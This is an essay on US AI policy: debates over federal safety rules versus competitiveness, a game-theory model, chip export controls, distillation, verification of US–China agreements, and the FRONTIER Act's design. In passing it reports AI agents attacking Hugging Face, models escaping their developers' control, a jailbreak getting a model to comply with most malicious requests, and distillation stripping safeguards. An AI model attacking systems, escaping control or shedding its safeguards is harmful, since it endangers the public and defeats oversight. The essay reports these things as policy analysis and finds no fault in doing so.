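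OpenAI has changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. On November 30, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen add that the proposal would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

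The change at Google is harder to judge. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the September call for a slowdown, and in November he endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Neither step conflicts with what Google asked for in 2025, because a company can support a global pact and still want Washington to override California's rules.

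Sacks would say that the leading companies now want rules because they are big enough to comply with them. That may be part of the reason, but Amodei confirmed that Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, which no law required. A simpler explanation for their change in position is the attack on Hugging Face, which came between the two sets of statements.

None of these leaders has rejected the whole competitiveness argument. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", referring to the race among American companies, but he said the industry would need the government's help with international coordination. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He accepts that losing the lead to China would be very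 damaging and wants to keep export controls on China, but he doubts that audits and a wait of two or three months would lose that lead. His disagreement with Sacks is thus partly about how much time the United States can spare, a factual question they could in principle settle.

### Abiri's objections

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest critique of the argument. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He judges it on its own terms, asking whether deregulation would make a country more secure. He thinks it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation a great deal, and that racing ahead without safeguards improves security on balance. These are close to the premises above, except that he has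 no separate premise about whether rivals will slow down.

Abiri argues that an American lead would not last, because AI capabilities spread fast. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. In his view, it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. The speed of this change also counts against the idea that a lost lead is gone for good, because if Chinese developers could catch up that quickly, American ones could too.

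The best reply is that followers may not catch up as easily as they have in the past. Catching up is easy while they can learn from the leader's published work and products. It could become much harder if the leader keeps its best models private and uses them to design the next ones. Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down, but the same trend makes being second more dangerous. A narrow gap also makes delay riskier in the short run. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the claim that a lead lasts, but it doesn't show that the United States has time to slow down.

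On cost, Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation. Clear rules reduce uncertainty, and companies report that well-designed governance makes development smoother. He adds that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD and did not destroy the car industry. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, including one review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally small.

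A skeptic can answer that companies would adopt a practice without a law if it saved them money, so a law matters mostly for practices that cost them money. The comparison with cars is also weaker because a foreign carmaker had to meet American emissions standards to sell in the United States, whereas a foreign AI developer can give away a model that anyone may download. An exhaust filter raises the price of a car, while a waiting period gives a rival extra time. Abiri's evidence applies much better to safety plans and incident reports than to a 90-day wait.

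His security argument covers three periods. In the near term, he expects deregulation to help adversaries spread false information and break into computer systems. Later, frontier models could guide small groups through the steps of making a biological weapon. In the long run, countries would race to deploy systems they could not control. He concludes that each country's rush to deregulate leaves all of them more vulnerable, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

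American rules do not take dangerous tools away from an adversary that can build its own or download someone else's. This somewhat weakens the case for rules aimed at propaganda and biological weapons, but it matters much less for rules aimed at models that escape their developer's control. It does not weaken the case for making developers protect their model weights from theft, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. Such rules would help preserve the lead that Trump and Sacks want to keep.

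### A two-country game

A simple game shows how two countries could each reason sensibly and both end up worse off. The United States and one rival each decide whether to regulate their AI developers. They split a prize from AI worth 10 points. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one regulates, it gets 3 and the other gets 7. Each country that does not regulate also causes harm *h*, which both countries suffer in full because dangers such as an escaped model or an engineered virus can cross borders.

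These are the results for the United States. The rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | American result | With *h* = 1 | With *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regulate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the rival regulates | 7 − *h* | 6 | 4 |
| Only the United States regulates | 3 − *h* | 2 | 0 |
| Neither regulates | 5 − 2*h* | 3 | −1 |

Suppose first that *h* is 1. If the rival regulates, the United States gets 6 points without rules and 5 with them. If the rival does not regulate, the United States gets 3 points without rules and 2 with them. It does better without rules either way, and so does the rival. Both therefore choose not to regulate and get 3 points each, although joint rules would have given each of them 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two countries agreed to regulate, each would be tempted to break the agreement, because breaking it alone would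 raise its score from 5 points to 6.

With *h* at 3, the choice reverses, and the United States does better by regulating whatever the rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 4 if the rival regulates, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival does not. In the second case the rival gets 4 points. Under the competitiveness argument, that outcome would be a defeat, but Americans would be worse off if neither country regulated.

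The better choice changes at *h* = 2, where the two are equally good. Whatever the rival does, a country that drops its rules gains 2 points of the prize and suffers *h* more points of harm from its own developers. So Congress should regulate alone when the harm the rules prevent to Americans outweighs the advantage the country loses. This applies premise 4 as a test, which a lighter rule passes more easily. An audit requirement that shifted the split only from 5–5 to 4.8–5.2 would be worth adopting alone if it prevented more than 0.2 points of harm.

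Even an uncertain harm can justify acting alone. A 10 percent chance of losing 30 points in a catastrophe is an average loss of 3 points, which is enough. If Trump is right that the danger is a hoax, *h* is close to zero and even joint rules gain almost nothing. Much of the disagreement about competitiveness is therefore about the size of the danger.

### What the game leaves out

The most important simplification is the assumption that each unregulated country adds the same amount of harm. This fits the risk of an AI escaping but not the risk of biological weapons, because a terrorist needs only one model without safeguards.

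The game changes if both countries lose 3 points whenever one or both of them fail to regulate. If the rival does not regulate, the United States gets 0 points with rules and 2 without them, so it does worse by acting alone. If the rival does regulate, the United States gets 5 points with rules and 4 without. Each country therefore does best by matching the other. A lone American law would do little good, but a joint agreement would be easier to keep than in the original game because neither country would gain by breaking it. Which version applies depends on the danger a rule addresses, and a federal law will probably have to address several dangers.

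The model also assumes that the two countries start level and that each chooses only once. In reality the United States is ahead, which gives it some room to regulate first. Governments can also watch each other for years and respond, so a country might regulate for a trial period and drop the rules if its rival exploited them. They can choose how strictly to regulate, and they may disagree about *h*. A rival that thinks the danger is small will keep racing even if the United States is sure that it is large.

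The game fixes the prize at 10 points, which leaves out two important claims in the debate. The governors believe that safety rules would increase public trust and help AI to grow, which would enlarge the prize, while their opponents believe that rules would delay new medicines and other benefits, which would shrink it. The regulating country in the game also has no other tools. It cannot apply its rules to foreign products or restrict its rival's supply of chips, and either measure could reduce what it loses by acting alone.

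*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents a richer model, in which development teams race over many rounds to be the first to dominate some field of AI. Taking safety precautions costs a team money and slows it down, but a team that skips them risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and others may catch and punish it. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

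The results depend on the level of risk and on how soon a team can win. When a team can win soon, those that ignore safety tend to win the race, and society is worse off. But self-interest and the common good conflict only within a certain range of risk. Above that range, the danger is high enough for teams to take precautions in their own interest, much as the countries in the simple game do once *h* exceeds 2. Below it, society is better off if everyone moves fast, so a rule that slows them all does harm. The simple game has no such low-risk range because joint rules have no downside in it.

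Han and colleagues find that in a long race, teams are sometimes too careful and a government should encourage them to take more risk. This supports opponents' worry about overregulation, but only where the danger is modest. Because the finding applies to long races, someone who expects AI to dominate whole fields within a year or two should worry more about unsafe racing than someone who expects the contest to last for decades. Yet the people who most often say the race is nearly over are often also the strongest opponents of regulation.

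## The case for pairing domestic rules with export controls and agreements

People who take this third position accept that an American law leaves a gap abroad, and they want to narrow it with export controls, international agreements, or both. The United States can use export controls to slow its rivals' AI development, which gives American companies time to comply with safety rules, or it can persuade those rivals to agree to similar rules.

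Dario Amodei favors both domestic rules and export controls. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, he wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated such a ban. He instead asked the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, stop industrial-scale *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

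Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. Safety tests would not prevent that, because a government could train such a model in secret, but a shortage of chips might. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue goals their developers never intended, and he relies mainly on testing to address these risks. Chip controls help indirectly by making it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

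### Buying time for safety rules

The longer the American lead, the more easily developers can absorb a delay for safety tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, puts that lead at several months or more. It argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

The paper also argues that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson expressed the same fear about a moratorium.

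Yet a lead only makes safety rules easier to adopt. Trump says the United States is well ahead, and he has not asked Congress for binding safety rules on frontier models. If export controls succeeded and Congress did nothing, American developers could use the extra time to race one another.

*Export controls* are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. The most important ones for AI cover chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Those companies, and the makers of the machines they use, are in the United States and friendly places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A developer with more chips can also run more experiments, which can lead to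 better training methods.

### What the controls cover

The Biden administration began requiring licenses for sales of certain advanced chips to China in 2022. Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if it paid the United States 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge them case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

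The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on volume. If a company has shipped 100,000 of a given chip to American customers, it can send no more than 50,000 to China. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 is still the best chip China can buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

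Chip rental was a larger gap in the export controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company even at a site outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the company could still rent the same chips over the internet from someone else's data center. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

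A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already above that amount have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

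The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so a data center reaches the limit at roughly 760 H200s. If those chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, a plausible rate for training, they would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state frontier laws.

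The limit therefore seems low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a model of that size at one foreign site, with linked data centers counted as one site. A developer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected owners, but it would struggle to train a single model across them. The harder problem is that the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer who wants to evade the rule will hide who is behind the order.

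Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also describes Senate proposals to let Congress review chip licenses for China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Export controls, too, depend on other countries, because if only American firms stopped selling chipmaking machines, China could buy from their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

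### How well they work

Some of the best evidence for export controls comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name a shortage of computing power as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge".

There is also plenty of evidence that advanced chips reach China despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing such chips to China. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, yet Bessent said in November 2026 that the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales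 to the company. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council ended up writing the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Anthropic says Chinese developers are talented but stay close to the frontier through smuggling, rented chips and distillation. That explanation is hard to test while the loopholes are open, because any Chinese success can be attributed to another loophole. The November rule should make it easier to test. Amodei's case will look much stronger if the rule holds and Chinese developers fall well behind over the next year or two. If they keep pace with far fewer American chips, talent and better methods matter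 more than he thinks.

### Distillation

A developer can distill a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, because the rival has already done the computation needed to learn what a good answer looks like. The developer can leave out the original's safeguards, since it chooses which answers to train on.

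Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. It wants Congress to state clearly that such operations are illegal and to help American developers share information about them with each other and the government. A White House office has published a memo on the problem, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill.

Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells models that others copy. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned the practice, but they share that interest. The Chinese sources Anthropic cites are more persuasive. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" that Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut. The practice is therefore fairly well established, but it is unclear how much of China's progress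 it accounts for.

A law against distillation would be hard to enforce against a laboratory with no staff or property in the United States. American developers can close suspicious accounts and check who their customers are, but anyone with access to a public model can copy its answers. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can never make them equal. If he is right, stopping distillation would widen the American lead, but failing to stop it would not by itself end that lead. Chip controls also help, since distillation still requires a lot of computing power.

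### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks tighter export controls could backfire. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he argues that licensed sales preserve American influence in China's AI market and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips and later sell them around the world.

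Huang made this case to Congress at a bad time. He had resigned in November after scrutiny of his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 1 he told lawmakers that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

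In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country, and that open models matter for innovation and can help researchers study safety. He did not ask for an end to export controls and said Nvidia's job was to comply with whatever the government decided. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but had come to see that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

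The senators wanted stricter export controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says of chips reaching China that "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accuses Huang of putting profit ahead of national security for years, and adds that people who disagree about regulating AI still agree on keeping it from the Chinese military. Export controls are therefore the easiest part of the third position politically, and Congress could well pass them without any domestic safety rules.

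Huang's argument depends on American chips keeping Chinese buyers from turning to Huawei, and there is little sign that they would. China started its largest chip programs before the American controls, and the cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips. Huang could reply that Chinese buyers learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on Nvidia, which would also explain why they have ordered so few. But if so, selling to China now would give its developers computing power without making them dependent on American chips.

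The lack of orders also gives the opposing side slightly less reason for alarm, because a license to sell H200s does little to help Chinese developers if they don't buy them. Smuggled and rented chips, which can be more advanced, probably matter more.

### What counts as winning

Scott told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and Huang says that America must win. Neither explains how anyone would know when the race was over. Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead, but objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over who builds the most capable models, who makes the best use of AI at home, whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and whose society stays stable through the change.

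The fronts require different policies. Huang's first concern is whose technology the world adopts, and by that measure a chip sold in China is a small American victory. Amodei cares most about who builds the most capable models, so he sees the same sale as a loss. They could therefore disagree about the sale even if they agreed on every fact about Huawei.

The definition also affects how much a safety rule sets a country back. In a race with a finish line, a three-month delay at the wrong time could lose everything, while in a contest that goes on for decades, the country would lose some ground that it might recover. Anthropic relies on both views to some extent, since it denies that there is a finish line but also says that the chance to lock in a lead may soon pass.

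### Agreements so far

The other route is to get rivals to accept rules of their own. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

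In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that could lead to it. Such a law would depend on restraint by other countries far more than an audit rule would.

Most of the international texts are weak. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries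 to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, but only governments can write and enforce one.

Talks between the United States and China matter more because China is, in Anthropic's view, the only other country with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments announced that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs,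 but analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and to set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not describe them. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

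None of these agreements limits what a company in either country may train or release, but they could still be useful. For example, a direct line might help if a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American networks, since US officials would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

Export controls and agreements can interfere with each other. If Trump is right about why Lutnick hesitated, concern for the relationship with China delayed action against a suspected smuggler. But the administration issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. Anthropic believes China will negotiate more seriously if the United States has a large lead. That is possible, but a government that is far behind may refuse any agreement that seems to make its disadvantage permanent.

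### Checking that a rival complies

How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what the parties promise. A promise to keep humans in military decisions is almost impossible to check, because that would require seeing weapons software and procedures that neither side will show the other. A limit on AI training is easier to check because large training runs need a lot of hardware.

A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so a register could record each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. Inspectors would first count the chips in data centers and compare the total with the register. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Finally, evaluators inside the companies would test the models and check that developers were not hiding others.

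By a rough calculation, a register that missed one smuggling operation the size of the Supermicro case could miss a whole frontier program. A developer needs about 15,000 H200s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, again at 40 percent of full speed. If each smuggled chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the $2.5 billion in that case would buy about 62,000 chips, enough for four such training runs at once. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

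Some of the pieces exist, mostly on the American side:

| What inspectors would check | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which helps detect smuggling | A shared register that includes Chinese-made chips |
| Use of data centers | American export agents' visits abroad with local police, as at Megaspeed in Singapore | A right for each country to inspect the other's sites |
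| Models inside companies | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies announced this fall | Similar access to Chinese developers |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can download and test them | A way to withdraw a model that fails |

*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that Nvidia will make smaller cloud companies verify the identity and location of the people who use its advanced chips. Nvidia designed these measures to enforce American export controls, and China is unlikely to accept an American company's software as a neutral means of inspection. A treaty would probably need equipment that both governments could take apart and examine.

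Secrecy is an even greater obstacle. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a data center complies with the rules may also learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. Governments could reduce that risk by using instruments that report only totals, or inspectors from a third country, but they have not agreed on either.

### The risk that would remain

Even if export controls held and China signed an agreement, Americans would still face some danger from foreign models. How much a US lead in AI reduces that danger depends on how fast defenders can use the extra time.

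The outlook is more hopeful for software. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos, its model that finds security flaws, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A few months of such work before rivals have a similar model can remove many of the weaknesses they would exploit. Hospitals and utilities that are slow to install the fixes would benefit less.

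The risk is much worse in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while the defense would take several years even in the best case. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be too short. Current safeguards on Chinese models offer little protection. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while comparable American models complied with 8 percent. Users can also remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, whichever country it comes from.

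An agreement would therefore be most valuable on biological weapons, and it may also be easiest to reach there. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because a pandemic would harm China too. The agreement could be as narrow as a promise by both countries to test models for the ability to help create biological weapons before anyone releases the weights. Each government could partly check compliance by downloading and testing the other country's models, but it would discover a violation only after the release.

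The danger from a foreign model that escapes its developer's control depends on how capable the model is and how carefully the developer contains it. Chip controls may limit capability, but they don't make developers more careful, and they could make a developer less careful if it is short of chips and uses all of them to catch up. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Rules on American developers would protect Americans less as Chinese developers caught up.

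Chip controls are the only measure in Amodei's plan that directly helps against the secret military model he fears most, and they work only while China cannot make enough good chips itself. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and Anthropic's figures for Huawei support this view.

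## Enforcing rules on developers in the United States

An American court can fine a company in San Francisco or order it to hand over its records, whatever the law is in China. But enforcing a federal framework also requires Congress to define whom the law covers and what they must do. Outsiders need a way to check whether companies comply, an agency needs staff who can understand the evidence, and the penalty has to be large enough to matter to a very rich company.

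Two proposals from 2026 are detailed enough to compare on these points. The Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on published risk plans and outside audits. Dario Amodei's outline for a federal law would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI.

### Where the proposals stand

Obernolte and Trahan released their text as a discussion draft on June 4. On July 23 they introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

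After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pushed for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

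Amodei has not published a bill, and he calls his proposal an early outline. Besides risk assessments, audits and the wait of 60 to 90 days, it would place outside evaluators inside companies, set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and let the government block risky training.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Amodei's outline (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers |
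| Main duties | Publish and follow a risk plan, report incidents, undergo audits | Assess risks, test models, limit and delay the use of AI to build better AI |
| How outsiders see compliance | Audits every six months by licensed verification organizations | Audits, and evaluators who work inside the company |
| What the government must be able to do | License auditors and judge their reports | Judge whether planned training is too risky |
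| Main sanction | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and court orders | Blocking the training |

Some critics think the House draft is too weak. The House Democrats' commission on AI thought it fell short of the scale of the problem, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), and Roll Call reports a similar complaint from a safety group. Others think the draft is too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an industry objection that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. OpenAI, however, has endorsed the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. David Sacks has criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, a charge that applies to some extent to any law with high fixed costs.

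### Whom the law covers

The House draft uses the same compute threshold as the state frontier laws, 10^26 operations. That threshold already looks out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of the company's training computation have usually been too high.

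Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer under the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), because "most" implies that at least one model crossed the compute threshold. But the draft's main duties apply model by model. The company has to cover each "frontier model" in its risk plan and in the report it publishes at release. If Anthropic trained its best model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it could release that model without a report. A new company that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under these rules.

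*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter but warns that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. The law would no longer cover it, because that is only a ninth of the threshold.

Distillation makes the count even less reliable. The draft counts computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes to the model, but it does not mention the computation that went into a larger model whose answers the developer used for training. A company could use far more than 10^26 operations to train a model that it never releases, then sell a smaller one trained on that model's answers.

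Congress could lower the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028. Many of them would be unremarkable by then, although a revenue test could exempt small companies. The forecast may be too high if it relies on the kind of public estimates that Kaplan corrects.

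A moving threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far, so it would rise as the industry grew. But a company might need confidential information about a rival's training runs to find out whether the law applied to it.

### Measuring ability instead of computation

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a text. If it gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many fragments. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of 25 percent has a loss of 1.39, which falls to 0.69 if the probability rises to 50 percent.

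Under Pachocki's plan, companies would each adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over computation because better training methods lower it immediately. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss is a model's error in predicting text, and developers measure it before *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the permitted loss and keep making the model more capable in the second stage. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. One company's loss on its private code is hard to compare with a rival's loss on news articles, so a regulator would need a common test text and would have to keep it secret from the companies.

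Tests of what a finished model can do measure the danger that the law is about more directly. A regulator could test whether the model can break into a network or help with a biological weapon, however much computation went into it. But METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, finds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure even as they improve quickly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A developer also needs to know before training whether it must keep records and secure the weights, and the test results aren't available then.

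The best option is probably to cover companies instead of individual models. If a company spent more than a set amount on AI research and computing, its duties would apply to all of its most capable models, however it trained them. Accountants know how to check spending, and California's November report recommends something similar for deciding which developers count as large. A compute threshold could still cover companies that spent less, and tests of ability could determine which models need the strictest safeguards.

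Whatever measure Congress picks will need updating. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Commerce Department could change key definitions by regulation. The draft is less clear. It lets the department define a "substantial modification" to a model, but for the term "frontier model" it only requires a federal official to send Congress recommended changes every year. If Congress wants the department to move the threshold, it should say so in the statute.

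### What companies would have to do

The draft's basic duties resemble those in the state laws: a published risk plan, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days. The two reporting duties apply to any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue.

The privacy association IAPP notes that the draft greatly expands the audit requirement in Illinois, with reviews every six months. The auditor must also judge whether the company's plan is good enough, so that a company can't pass just by following a weak plan.

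The plan must reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard could permit large risks. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass if it brought its users $2 billion in benefits. Most people would not accept those odds from a nuclear power plant, and the people harmed might not be the ones who benefit. A fixed limit on the probability of disaster would be stricter, but no one can yet estimate such probabilities precisely enough to enforce one.

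If the auditor finds the plan inadequate, the company must disclose the finding and describe the steps it has taken in response, "if any". The fines in the audit section are for refusing an audit, withholding access or records, failing to file a report, or lying in it. They don't cover failing to fix a known weakness. The federal official who oversees the auditors could close this gap by writing regulations on when repairs are mandatory, but a reluctant official could leave it open.

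The draft would also create a gap, because it would displace state laws on AI development as soon as it took effect but give large developers up to a year to publish their risk plans and hire an auditor. The whole framework would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, which leaves about two years of audits. Courts would also have to decide which state duties survive, because the draft preserves state laws on what happens once a model is deployed. A state rule that requires a safety report at release could plausibly count as regulating either development or deployment.

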